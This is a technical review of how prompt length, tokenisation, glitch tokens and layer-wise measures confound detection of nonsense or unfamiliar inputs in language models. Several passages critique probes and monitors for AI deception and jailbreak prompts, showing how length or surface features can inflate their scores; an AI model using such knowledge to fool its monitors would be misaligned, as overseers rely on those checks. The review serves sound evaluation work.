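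Prompt length also affects direct measures of the attention sink. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) count a head as having a sink if its weight on the first token, averaged over all positions, exceeds 0.3. The first position can attend only to itself, so it always contributes a weight of 1. A head that spreads its weight evenly therefore averages 0.34 on the first token when the prompt length T is 8 tokens, which passes the threshold, but only 0.07 when T is 64. Gu and colleagues found that fewer heads tend to pass as prompts get longer, and they advise fixing T, for instance at 64, to make comparisons fair.

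### Averages, sums and maxima

Length affects other measures through the way they combine tokens. Total surprisal and the total distance the internal state travels grow with every added token. Averages can also be affected, because early tokens differ from later ones. When Han and colleagues plotted the vectors that leave the second layer of Llama-2, roughly the first 25 positions lay in regions far from the rest. A 16-token prompt falls entirely within that range, while most of a 64-token prompt lies outside it. The average state, and any trajectory computed from it, can therefore shift with length alone.

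A measure that takes the maximum over a prompt's tokens tends to rise with prompt length, because more tokens could produce a high value. Suppose the measure is the largest jump from one token to the next, and each token of ordinary text has a 2% chance of producing a jump above some threshold, independently of the others. At least one such jump then appears in 28% of 16-token prompts and 73% of 64-token prompts. The greatest settling depth in a prompt tends to rise with length for the same reason.

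### How random strings become more tokens

Many tokenisers build their vocabulary from single characters or bytes. They find the most common pair of neighbouring pieces in a large body of text, add the merged pair as a new piece, and repeat this tens of thousands of times. A random string contains few sequences that were common enough to merge, so the tokeniser splits it into short pieces.

The example below compares five ordinary words with five random strings of the same lengths. In the assumed split, every ordinary word is in the vocabulary, and the random strings break into pieces of one or two letters. Actual tokenisers will differ in the details.

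| | Ordinary text | Random letters |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The nurse read the letter | Xqv zwkfj vbnq gxk tpzrwd |
| Words | 5 | 5 |
| Characters, with spaces | 25 | 25 |
| Assumed pieces | The / nurse / read / the / letter | Xq / v / z / wk / fj / v / bn / q / g / xk / t / pz / rw / d |
| Tokens | 5 | 14 |
| Average entropy of an even head | 0.96 nats | 1.80 nats |

The two texts have the same number of words and characters, but one has nearly three times as many tokens, which almost doubles the entropy of an attention head that ignores content. Matching the prompts by word or character count would therefore not control for their length in tokens.

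The pieces themselves are also rare in ordinary text, because the tokeniser normally merges letters such as "q" or "xk" into longer pieces. The model has therefore had less training on them, and their surprisal is likely to be high. Pseudowords probably fall between these strings and ordinary words, since their familiar endings can match existing pieces.

Sampling random tokens instead of random characters sets the token count exactly, but it makes the second problem worse. Natural text consists mostly of a small part of the vocabulary, while uniform sampling is as likely to pick the rarest token as "the".

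### Undertrained tokens

Some tokens are so rare that the model has hardly learned them. The best-known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a username that had its own token in the vocabulary shared by GPT-2 and GPT-3. In early 2023, a GPT-3 model asked to repeat the string replied "distribute". Other odd tokens led to evasions or insults, and " guiActiveUn" sometimes produced "You are a banana." By mid-February, ChatGPT no longer seemed to have the problem.

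The usual explanation is that the tokeniser gave these strings their own tokens, but the strings appeared rarely or never in the model's training data. Training therefore did little to make the tokens' vectors useful as input. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read and predict tokens, so training still adjusted them to make these tokens improbable as output. Merging can also leave behind intermediate pieces that almost never occur alone. For example, GPT-2 has a token for " TheNitrome" as well as one for the full name, " TheNitromeFan".

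Later work gave developers ways to search for these tokens. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes automatic methods for finding undertrained tokens and applies them to a wide range of openly available models. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) analyses 7,895 such tokens and finds candidates by looking for clusters among token vectors. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a repair that re-tokenises the affected text without changing the model's weights.

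*GlitchProber* (2024) reports that undertrained tokens trigger abnormal attention patterns and abnormal activity in the feed-forward networks. A single undertrained token could therefore make a random-token prompt look abnormal. If 1% of a vocabulary were undertrained (an assumed figure), a prompt of 20 tokens drawn uniformly at random would have an 18% chance of including at least one, and a prompt of 64 would have a 47% chance. Experimenters can exclude these tokens before sampling. If a difference between random and ordinary text then disappears, the measure was responding to the undertrained tokens.

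### First, last and repeated tokens

The choice of tokens in a prompt can strongly affect how many attention heads have a first-token sink. Gu and colleagues compared natural text with repetitions of a single randomly chosen token. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads had the sink on natural text and none did on the repeated token. The sink also disappeared in LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, but in GPT2-XL the share of heads with it fell only from 77% to 62%.

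Position encoding explains the difference. In the LLaMA and Mistral models, position affects the attention weights but not the values that a head averages. If every token is the same, every position holds the same value vector, and any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. Every position therefore has the same state as the first at each layer. The first token normally attracts attention because its state is very different from the others, so when they all share that state, the attention disperses. GPT2-XL adds a different vector at each position, so its states stay distinct. The repeated token's meaning doesn't matter in this explanation, so a prompt that just repeats "yes" should have the same effect.

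The argument assumes that the repetition begins at the first position. Some software automatically adds a start-of-text token before the prompt, which can change the result. Barbero and colleagues removed that token in Gemma 7B and found that attention became much smoother. Without it, changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", disturbed the states of the other tokens much more. If an experimenter passes ordinary prompts through the standard tokeniser but builds random ones directly from token numbers, only the ordinary prompts may have a start token.

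Punctuation can change how an attention head behaves. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma's first layer that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. This head would behave differently on ordinary prose, which contains words like "don't", than on a string of random letters, which contains no apostrophes, whether or not the text made sense.

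Many measures use only the final position, so the prompt's last token can affect them. After "The capital of France is", the model has to predict a place name. If the prompt ends with a full stop, it has to predict how the next sentence starts, and if a random string stops in the middle of a word, it may be predicting more letters. Predictions for these different tasks may settle at different layers. Giving every prompt the same ending removes the mismatch, but the measurement then comes from a position after the text of interest.

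### Correcting for length

Before applying any correction, an experimenter can check how much length and other surface features reveal by themselves. For example, *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained a probe, a simple predictor that reads a model's internal state, to estimate from the end of a prompt how long the reply would be. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, a regression on prompt length and word frequencies achieved about half of the probe's improvement over a constant guess.

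Normalisation is the simplest correction. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) scales each head's entropy before averaging over heads, so that 0 means all attention is on a single token and 1 means it is spread evenly. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), which studies models of protein sequences, divides entropy by log(L + 2), where L + 2 is the length after tokenisation. That single divisor suits a model in which every position can attend to the whole sequence. Both methods put the scores on a common scale, but the entropy of a head with a strong sink still depends on length.

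Matching prompts within length bins requires no assumption about the shape of the length effect. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) compares benchmark questions (median 248 characters) with casual user prompts (median 113). It uses 30 length bins and takes equal numbers from both groups in each bin, which leaves 1,076 prompts per group. But these bins are based on characters, and the earlier example shows how much token counts can still differ. An OOD detector needs bins based on token counts. Wide bins can still leave a length difference between the groups. In a bin from 16 to 32 tokens, the ordinary prompts might cluster around 17 tokens and the nonsense around 31. A head that spreads its attention evenly has an average entropy of 1.97 nats at 17 tokens and 2.52 at 31. Narrower bins reduce this gap but leave fewer prompts in each bin.

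Matching prompts exactly on token count removes the remaining difference in length but introduces other differences. Keeping only pairs with equal token counts tends to select nonsense that looks unusually word-like and ordinary text full of names and numbers. Shortening the longer prompt changes its last token and may remove the part that matters.

Padding the shorter prompt keeps all the original text but adds tokens that the model also processes. *Rift* (2026) compares prompts that ask for honest answers with longer prompts that ask for lies, using 20 geographical facts and a small Qwen model. Its measure is a form of rank, which describes how many independent directions the model's internal states occupy. Adding repeated "Note:" tokens to the honest prompts until the lengths matched raised their score from 0.160 to 0.179, while the lie prompts stayed at 0.238. The measure still separated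 the two sets perfectly (AUROC 1.000), and the paper concludes that the gap reflects deception, not length. However, the gap shrank by about a quarter. Repeated filler is itself unusual text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of added length from the effect of repetition. The lie prompts also contained role-play instructions, which padding doesn't control for.

Regression keeps every prompt and subtracts the score expected at its length. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026), the score for an answer is a log-likelihood ratio summed over tokens, so it scales with length. Regressing out length changed the AUROC for single answers by at most 0.01 in every comparison but one, where it fell from 0.88 to 0.81. The paper uses the raw score for its main results, on the grounds that length is a legitimate signal if the method doesn't know in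 advance which writer produces longer answers. An operator who only wants to flag odd inputs could make the same argument. However, counting tokens would provide that part of the signal without any internal measurement, and a difference in length would not support the claim that the model processes nonsense on a different schedule.

A regression on length can also introduce errors if it assumes a straight line. For a head that spreads its attention evenly, a line through the average entropy at 16 and 64 tokens predicts 2.35 nats at 32 tokens, but the true value is 2.55, so medium-length prompts would all look slightly abnormal. If the nonsense prompts are all longer than the ordinary ones, fitting the curve to both groups together can make an effect of content look like an effect of length. Fitting it to ordinary prompts alone avoids this, as long as they cover the same range of lengths as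 the nonsense prompts.

Projecting out a length direction applies the same idea to the internal states. The experimenter finds the direction u, a vector of length 1, along which the states best predict token count, and replaces each state x with

x − (x·u)u

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, a study of how language models judge conflicting sources, Pradhan and Goley (2026) used a probe to separate prompts in which a source described a suitable statistical method from prompts in which it used technical jargon that didn't fit the task. The jargon prompts were shorter in all three subject areas, averaging 379 tokens against 384 for venture capital, 418 against 444 for marketing, and 438 against 479 for public health.

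A classifier using only prompt length reached a pooled AUROC of 0.81. It scored 0.49, about chance, for venture capital, where the length gap was 5 tokens, but 0.85 for marketing and 0.94 for public health. Pradhan and Goley trained their main probe on one subject and tested it on another, and it scored 0.92 on OLMo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model. After they projected out the length direction, it scored 0.79, with individual pairs of subjects ranging from 0.72 to 0.91. The probe therefore relied on more than the length direction, but the drop is large enough that the 0.92 alone would have been misleading. The 0.81 is not directly comparable with the probe's scores because the length classifier was trained and tested within the same subjects.

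The size of the drop doesn't measure how much of the original result came from length. Suppose two groups differ by (4, 3) and the length direction is (1, 0). Projecting out the length direction leaves a difference of (0, 3), whether the 4 came from length or from content that varied with it. The correction can also remove too little, because a model may represent length along several directions or nonlinearly.

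Removing a direction can improve a probe. When Pradhan and Goley projected out the density of technical terms in the source's message, the mean AUROC for their other model, Qwen 32B, rose from 0.83 to 0.93. Technical terms were denser in the unsuitable methods for two of the subjects and in the suitable methods for the third, so the density direction had been causing errors when the probe was transferred between subjects.

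## Do strange inputs take more layers to process?

A standard transformer uses the same number of layers for strange text as for ordinary text. Researchers have instead studied the layer at which the model's provisional prediction of the next token settles, and the layer at which some measurement of its internal states can distinguish an odd input from a normal one.

These two layers can be far apart. Suppose a model reads "The baker near the school bakes sunlight". By layer 20, the state at "sunlight" might differ clearly from the state at "bread" in the normal version. But in both versions, the most likely next token is a full stop, and that prediction might settle at layer 5. Settling depth would then not reveal an anomaly that is easy to detect from the states.

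### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Each layer adds an update to the vector it receives. If h(ℓ) is the vector at some position after layer ℓ, and u(ℓ) is the update that layer ℓ adds, the final vector in a model with L layers is

h(L) = h(ℓ) + u(ℓ+1) + … + u(L)

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, sets the remaining updates to zero and treats h(ℓ) as the final vector.

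1. Take the vector h(ℓ) at the position of interest.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector to the range the output head normally receives.
3. Multiply the result by the output head's matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.
4. Take the exponential of each logit and divide by the sum, so that the scores become probabilities.

These steps give the model's actual next-token distribution at the last layer and provisional distributions at earlier layers. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the provisional distributions as moving from diffuse to sharp. The formula in *LLM Microscope* (2025) leaves out step 2. This affects any measure of certainty, because lengthening a vector without changing its direction produces larger logits and a sharper distribution.

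The logit lens can mislead because training normally fits the output head to the last layer only. Intermediate vectors may store the same information in other directions or at another scale. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that, in the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the lens systematically favours some vocabulary items until the very end of the network. The lens also works poorly on BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. Even a good reading is limited, because later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highly at layer 10, and information the model uses later may never appear as a top-ranked token (*PatchLens*, 2026).

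The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer. Before steps 2 to 4, it replaces h(ℓ) with

A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)

The experimenter keeps the model's weights fixed and trains the matrix A(ℓ) and the vector b(ℓ) so that the resulting prediction matches the model's final one as closely as possible. On the 560-million-parameter BLOOM, the corrected predictions had much lower perplexity than those of the logit lens.

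A tuned lens trained on ordinary text may be less accurate on the states that OOD inputs such as nonsense produce. The provisional predictions could then look unsettled even if the model's processing is no slower. A tuned lens can also learn to anticipate what later layers usually do, which would make predictions on ordinary text appear to settle earlier. Running both lenses shows whether a result depends on the choice of lens.

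### Working out a settling depth

The settling depth is easiest to work out for two candidate answers. Their log-odds are the logarithm of the first answer's probability minus the logarithm of the second's. Log-odds are positive when the first answer is more probable, and log-odds of 2.4 mean it is about 11 times as probable as the second.

The table gives invented log-odds for two 12-layer models. The first two columns of values come from model A, and the last comes from model B, which is weaker.

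| Layer | A: Springfield over Chicago, "The capital of Illinois is" | A: Paris over Marseille, "The capital of France is" | B: Springfield over Chicago, "The capital of Illinois is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −1.1 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| 5 | −1.7 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| 6 | −2.1 | 2.5 | −1.2 |
| 7 | −1.4 | 3.1 | −1.4 |
| 8 | −0.5 | 3.8 | −1.6 |
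| 9 | 0.3 | 4.4 | −1.8 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 4.9 | −1.7 |
| 11 | 1.9 | 5.3 | −1.6 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 5.6 | −1.5 |

Model A settles on Springfield at layer 9. Layer 1 also favours Springfield, but that doesn't count because the preference reverses at layer 2. On the question about France, model A settles at layer 1. Model B also settles at layer 1, on the wrong answer.

Nonsense prompts usually have no right or wrong answer, so the log-odds between the two are not much use for them. For any prompt, an experimenter can instead find the earliest layer where the top token in the whole vocabulary matches the final one and continues to match from that layer onward. This measure is more sensitive to small changes than log-odds, because any of tens of thousands of tokens could briefly rank first.

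### Competing answers in 18 language models

In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) used the logit lens to test whether models initially favour a tempting wrong answer. They studied 18 language models from six families, ranging from 124 million to 405 billion parameters, and two image classifiers.

The five text tasks were recalling capitals, choosing between two possible capitals, classifying animals, inferring a worker's gender from a cue in the text, and judging whether a syllogism is valid. In each task, some items had a wrong answer that people find tempting, such as Chicago as the capital of Illinois or "fish" for a whale, while the rest had a less tempting one.

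Hu and colleagues measured settling in two ways. Time to decision is the earliest layer from which the log-odds never again favour the wrong answer. (The formula printed in the paper takes the latest such layer, which would always be the last one, so it can't be what the researchers intended.) Change of mind measures how strongly the model favoured the wrong answer before moving away from it. If m is the lowest log-odds at any layer, it equals

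min(0, final log-odds) − m

when m is negative, and zero otherwise. In the table above, model A has a time to decision of 9 and a change of mind of 2.1 for Illinois. For France the values are 1 and 0.

Time to decision was generally longer for items with a tempting wrong answer. Change of mind was generally larger too, except in the gender and syllogism tasks. Mid-sized models tended to have the largest change of mind, while the largest models had the shortest time to decision and the smallest gap between items with and without a tempting wrong answer. The tuned lens gave qualitatively similar results on the models that had a trained lens available.

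These averages can be late either because a model takes many layers to reach the right answer or because it settles on the wrong one immediately. A model that never favours the correct answer gets the maximum time to decision, so model B would score 12 even though its preference never changed. On capitals with a tempting alternative, the smallest GPT-2 favoured the wrong answer at every layer.

The study also provides little evidence about unfamiliar text, because its text items vary in how tempting the wrong answer is. Half of the 192 syllogisms do use invented words, as in "Some pand are ing. All ing are phrite." The paper's counts imply that these 96 items make up two-thirds of the group without a tempting wrong answer, and decisions generally came earlier in that group. Hu and colleagues do not report the invented-word items separately, so this is weak evidence, but it does not support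 the idea that invented words alone cause a long delay.

### Do the layers add anything to the final output?

A model's final prediction already has a probability and an entropy, so a measure that uses every layer is useful only if it adds information beyond those two. Hu and colleagues tested whether it does by trying to predict human behaviour. For the capitals, they recorded people's answers, response times and, in the recall task, keystrokes. The animal data came from an earlier experiment that tracked 108 people's mouse movements.

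The baseline regression used four measures from the language model's final layer: the entropy, the rank and log-probability of the correct answer, and its log-odds over the wrong one. A second regression added one measure of how the prediction had developed across layers. A Bayes factor measured how much better one regression accounted for the data than the other.

Many of the added measures, including time to decision and change of mind, improved the prediction, whether the baseline used the last layer or the middle one. The benefit depended on the task, the model and the human measure, and many of the individual correlations were close to zero. Still, this is good evidence that how a prediction develops across layers can contain information that the final prediction lacks.

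Only the image task used inputs that Hu and colleagues describe as OOD. The images came from 17 datasets of everyday objects, altered, for example, by changing the visual style or adding noise. Because these images had no paired wrong answer, the researchers could not calculate time to decision or change of mind. They instead tracked the entropy and the probability and rank of the correct category, and again found that changes across layers helped predict human accuracy and response times. The results support a link between layer dynamics and how hard people find an image. They do not show that those dynamics could identify an altered image, because the experiment did not test whether the model's answer settles in later layers for altered images than for ordinary ones.

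### Slow convergence and wrong answers

Other studies compare settling with a model's own errors. Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, found that how quickly a model's internal states converge to a stable output representation reflects uncertainty about the token. They also proposed a detector based on cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between two distributions. They showed on a set of idioms that the detector could help separate correct tokens from incorrect ones. Idioms are a special case, because their wording is nearly fixed and a reader can easily tell whether an ending is right.

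A broader test found a consistent but weak relationship. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) measured settling depth with the tuned lens and correlated it with whether the model's answer was wrong. Across models and datasets, 97% of the correlations were positive, but 80% were below 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67 if right and wrong answers are equally common and their settling depths follow normal distributions with the same spread. Most of the correlations were therefore too weak for settling depth to detect errors well by itself.

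In *LayerLens*, a master's project at the University at Buffalo, Rathi (2026) reports a stronger result. Rathi tracked the rank of the actual next token through the 28 layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 2,000 sentences of news, science, fiction and social media, and separately analysed 500 sentences of code. An uncertainty score based on these ranks had an AUROC of 0.815 for identifying wrong predictions, compared with 0.778 for the final probability. When the final probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, however, the rank-based score had an AUROC of only 0.601, compared with 0.837 for the final probability.

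The comparison favours the path because its score uses the rank of the correct token, giving the most weight to the share of layers in which that token was in the top ten. The correct next token isn't available while a model is generating an answer, so the score couldn't be calculated then. It could be calculated while the model reads a prompt, but so could the token's surprisal, which the study doesn't include as a baseline.

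Rathi found that when tokens rose sharply in rank only in the last quarter of the layers, the model's final prediction was wrong for 86.1% of them, even when a synonym or a similar word counted as correct. The final probability averaged 0.035 for these tokens and 0.166 for those that rose early, so it contains at least some of the same information, although Rathi argues that it cannot reveal this pattern.

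Rathi's measure of settling also shows how improbability can look like delay. A token settles when its rank stays exactly the same for five consecutive layers, and a token that never settles gets the value 28. Conjunctions averaged 21.9 and proper nouns 27.9. A five-layer run must begin by layer 24, so if the settling point is the start of the run, an average of 27.9 means that fewer than one in twenty proper nouns settled.

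The reason is probably that Qwen3-0.6B has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so a token far down the list can move from rank 4,310 to rank 4,312 without any important change. Tokens at or near the top are much more likely to keep the same rank. In a string of random tokens, the actual next token is usually far down the list, so almost every position would get a value of 28. The measure might flag such a string very reliably, but mainly because its tokens were improbable.

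Word types create a similar problem. Conjunctions, determiners and prepositions settled earlier than nouns and verbs in all four kinds of text. An ordinary sports report full of names could therefore appear to settle later than a grammatical sentence that mixes invented words with many familiar function words.

### Could nonsense settle early?

The model's prediction could plausibly settle at a later or earlier layer for nonsense than for ordinary text. It might settle later because no continuation stands out. Suppose two tokens lead the final prediction, and the log-odds between them at layer 20 differ from the final log-odds by a normally distributed amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the final log-odds are 3, the two tokens are in the wrong order at layer 20 about 0.1% of the time. If the final log-odds are 0.2, they are in the wrong order 42% of the time. The fluctuations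 are equally large in both cases, but the prediction appears to settle much later when the two tokens are nearly tied.

But a model might also form a generic prediction in an early layer and keep it through the later ones. After a string of random letters, for example, a line break could be the top prediction from layer 4 onwards because nothing in the string supports a more specific continuation. Repetition can have the same effect. After "blick dax wug blick dax wug blick dax", the model can copy "wug" from earlier in the input without any information about what the words mean.

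Rathi interprets some paths in which the correct token stays at a low rank as the model committing early to a wrong candidate. This would be the same behaviour, but the correct token's rank doesn't show which token ranked first or whether the top token changed from layer to layer.

A fair test would need to vary familiarity and predictability separately.

| | Next token easy to predict | Next token hard to predict |
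|---|---|---|
| Familiar text | "The capital of France is" | "The winning lottery number was" |
| Unfamiliar text | "blick dax wug blick dax wug blick dax" | Random tokens |

If settling depth reflects unfamiliarity, both prompts in the bottom row should settle later than the prompts above them. If it reflects low confidence, both prompts in the right-hand column should settle later than those on the left. Testing for conflict and difficulty requires further prompts. The Illinois prompt has a tempting wrong answer, while "Seventeen times three is" requires a calculation but has no obvious competing answer.

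The evidence on settling so far concerns conflict and error, which can both occur in familiar text. None of the studies above makes the comparison in the table. Late settling is therefore a reasonable sign that a prediction may be uncertain, but there is little basis for treating it as a sign of unfamiliar text.

### When BERT-style models register an anomaly

An anomaly can be readable before the prediction settles, or without affecting settling at all. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, measured this in three early transformers with 12 layers each: BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They ran 1,000 ordinary English sentences through each model and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the token vectors at every layer. A token in a new sentence then received the score

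G = −ln p(y)

where y is its vector and p is the fitted density. The score is high when the vector lies far from those of ordinary text, after allowing for how much ordinary vectors vary in each direction. Li and colleagues call it surprisal, but it measures distance between internal states and not the probability of a token. A sentence's score is the sum over its tokens.

The method needs no examples of anomalies, so it is closer to a practical OOD detector than a classifier trained on labelled nonsense is. But it needs a reference set, and its accuracy varied somewhat with the kind of text in that set.

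The researchers tested it on pairs of sentences in which one version contained an error of grammar, meaning or common sense.

| Type of anomaly | Example | Where RoBERTa's scores rose |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word form | "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" | Layers 3–4 |
| Verb that doesn't fit its subject or object | "The plane sailed through the air and laughed on the runway" | Layer 9 and above |
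| Implausible event | "Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime" | No layer |

Sentences such as "The pilot amazed the airplane" were the one exception among the errors of meaning, because they raised the score in early layers, much as grammatical errors did. Li and colleagues therefore caution that the distinction may not be between grammar and meaning. The result also varied between models, and in BERT and XLNet only grammatical errors raised the scores.

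The implausible events show that an anomaly can affect a prediction without moving the internal states far from normal. When Li and colleagues masked the critical word, RoBERTa gave the plausible word a higher probability in 94% of the pairs about defendants and sheriffs, but the distance score did no better than chance on the same sentences.

Word frequency complicates the results from early layers. In all three models, rare tokens were far from the centre of the distribution in the lower layers, and this effect weakened in higher layers. On random tokens, an early-layer score could therefore mostly reflect rare vocabulary. The study's psycholinguistic sentences control for frequency more carefully, but real prompts given to a deployed detector would not.

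### Impossible endings in Phi-2

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025, *In Machina N400*) looked for a similar signal in Phi-2, a left-to-right language model with 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They built 1,520 sentences from one template, all with the same number of words and the same grammatical structure. Half ended with a plausible word ("The baker near the school bakes bread") and half with an impossible one ("The baker near the school bakes sunlight").

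For each layer, they averaged all the values in the internal state across all tokens and trained a classifier on that single number. On held-out sentences, classification was reliably better than chance in layers 18 to 30 and peaked at layer 22, with an AUROC of 0.723. The groups clearly differ, but the classifier would make many errors if used to flag individual sentences.

The matched template removes many of the problems in earlier comparisons. Phi-2 processes text from left to right, so the two sentences in a pair produce identical states at every token before the last word, and any difference must begin with that word. However, several features of the experiment limit what it shows about timing.

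The classifier's input averages thousands of values, which can cancel out a change in which some values rise and others fall. The unchanged tokens earlier in the sentence dilute whatever remains. A classifier with access to the full vector at the last word might find the anomaly much earlier, and the paper's other analysis gives some reason to suspect this. The participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions the states occupy, was higher for impossible sentences in layers 1 to 6, by up to 1.9 dimensions, and the difference had disappeared by layer 12. This difference weakens the researchers' conclusion that the signal is absent from the first layers, although they report no significance test for it.

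The last words may also differ in ways unrelated to the violation. Token counts varied by one or two between sentences, which changes the average even if the model doesn't respond to the anomaly. If words such as "sunlight" and "gravity" are rarer or more abstract than "bread" and "murals", the classifier could learn that difference instead. It could also memorize specific words, because the sentences came from a fixed list of professions and objects, and the same word could appear in both training and test data. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou acknowledge this possible leakage.

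A better test would use each final word in both conditions. For example, "sunlight" could also end a plausible sentence, such as "The scientist at the station measures sunlight", so that a classifier could not succeed by recognising the word. The test would also vary the position of the violation, which always came in the last word, and include other models.

Both studies found signals of semantic anomalies in the later layers, but Li and colleagues found them in only one of three models, and the two studies measured different properties of the hidden states. Neither study shows that the models needed more layers to predict what came after the odd word.

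### Entropy across layers on adversarial prompts

In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) combined the logit lens with a measure of change from token to token to try to detect harmful requests. They call these requests jailbreak prompts, although they did not check whether any of them got past a model's safety training. The requests are mostly understandable English, so they are a different kind of OOD input from nonsense. The reference set was ordinary chat requests and other harmless prompts.

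The researchers used the logit lens at each of eight layers to get a next-token distribution for every position in the prompt, then calculated the entropy of each distribution. Unlike attention entropy, this measures how uncertain the provisional prediction is. Their main score, monotonicity, was the share of steps between consecutive tokens on which this entropy moved in a chosen direction. A harmful request was indicated by a downward trend in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but by an upward trend in Gemma-7b.

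At a layer about 69% of the way through each model, the score separated harmful from harmless prompts with an average AUROC of 0.941 for Llama and Qwen and 0.759 for Gemma. The researchers then kept the models and harmful datasets the same but replaced the harmless prompts with benign ones from JailbreakBench, which are designed to resemble harmful requests (for example, "Explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste"). The average AUROC fell to 0.348 for Llama, 0.347 for Qwen and 0.436 for Gemma, so the harmless prompts now tended to score higher than the harmful ones.

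Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how prompts are built, not whether they are harmful, and that it is meaningful only relative to a chosen set of benign prompts. This is a fair reading, but prompt length could also explain some of the result. If entropy fell at each of the first ten steps of any prompt, as the context became clearer, and then rose or fell at random, it would fall on about 92% of the steps in a 12-step prompt and about 53% in a 200-step prompt. A short harmful request would then look very different from a long chat message, but much like a short request for harmless advice. The four JailbreakBench examples printed in the paper are 8 to 11 words long.

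The appendix gives another reason to suspect that surface features explain the separation. The highest entropy at any token, measured at Llama's first layer, had an AUROC of 0.930, almost as high as the main result from layer 22. The model has done very little processing by then, and a maximum can change with prompt length alone. Every AUROC in these appendix tables is above 0.5, which suggests that the researchers chose the direction of each feature after seeing how it performed. Even so, the first-layer result makes it harder to attribute the separation to something that develops in the middle of the network.

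Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that prompt length and tokenisation affect this kind of entropy. They did not compare their scores with length or perplexity, and list both comparisons as future work.

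## Do attention and token-by-token activity change when text makes no sense?

Attention changes at an unexpected word, but the direction of the change depends on the model, layer and head. Most of the evidence comes from sentences with one wrong word or from ordinary text on a new subject, and very little comes from passages that are nonsense throughout. There is even less evidence on how a model's internal activity fluctuates over a long run of tokens, and it concerns disordered output more than unfamiliar input.

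### Two measures of attention

Researchers measure both attention entropy, which rises as a head spreads its weight more evenly, and self-attention weight, the share of a token's attention that falls on the token itself. The two can change independently. For example, suppose a head processes the last word of the four-token text "Farmers sell fresh eggs", and then the last word of "Farmers sell fresh clouds". The table gives one invented pattern of weights for "eggs" and two for "clouds".

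| Last word | Farmers | sell | fresh | Itself | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eggs | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.33 |
| clouds, pattern A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.31 |
| clouds, pattern B | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

For "eggs", the entropy is −(3 × 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 1.33. In both patterns for "clouds", the self-attention weight drops from 0.40 to 0.10, and the average weight on the other three words rises from 0.20 to 0.30. But the entropy hardly changes in pattern A and almost halves in pattern B. A drop in self-attention therefore doesn't show whether attention has become more diffuse.

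### One unexpected word

In *Attention-Likelihood Relationship in Transformers*, Ruscio, Maiorca and Silvestri (2023) measured self-attention weight in five models of the BERT family, in which each token can attend to the tokens after it as well as those before it. They used 20,285 example sentences from WordNet, a lexical database of English. In each sentence, they replaced one token of a meaningful word with a single token to which the model assigned a much lower probability, so the sentence length stayed the same. They then compared the attention weight at that position before and after the replacement.

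The main results come from one layer per model. Layers are numbered from 0, and the attention weights are averaged over all heads in the layer.

| Model | Layer | Original token | Unexpected token |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9 of 0–11 | 0.075 | 0.063 |
| DistilBERT | 4 of 0–5 | 0.065 | 0.045 |
| RoBERTa base | 11 of 0–11 | 0.124 | 0.043 |
| RoBERTa large | 23 of 0–23 | 0.134 | 0.046 |
| XLM-R | 11 of 0–11 | 0.132 | 0.051 |

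In the last layer of the two RoBERTa models and XLM-R, an unexpected token's weight on itself was less than 40% of the original token's. Ruscio and colleagues conclude that a model relies less on an unexpected token and more on its context, particularly in higher layers.

Their layer-by-layer results are less uniform. In BERT, self-attention rose in layers 2 to 8, for example from 0.038 to 0.060 in layer 7, and fell in the last three. In the RoBERTa models and XLM-R, it rose slightly in several layers just before the last one. The large drop therefore occurs in the final layer in these three models, and a detector that averaged over all layers would miss much of it.

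The researchers also claim that the attention taken away from the unexpected token spreads uniformly over the rest of the sentence. Their evidence is a statistical test that found no significant difference between the other attention weights before and after the replacement (p was about 0.5 for every model). But finding no significant difference doesn't show that the spread was even. The average weight on the other tokens has to rise when self-attention falls, as it does in both patterns for "clouds". The experiment therefore doesn't show whether attention entropy rose or fell.

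Word frequency could explain part of the drop. An improbable replacement will often be rarer than the original word, and *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) notes that attention in BERT often points to very frequent tokens, including punctuation. A rare word that fits the sentence might also attend little to itself. Comparing "Farmers sell fresh kale" with "Farmers sell fresh clouds" would help separate the effects of word frequency and poor fit.

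Punctuation matters more when the whole text is nonsense. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that delimiters and words with little meaning can also act as attention sinks in left-to-right models. A random string may contain more or fewer of them than ordinary prose.

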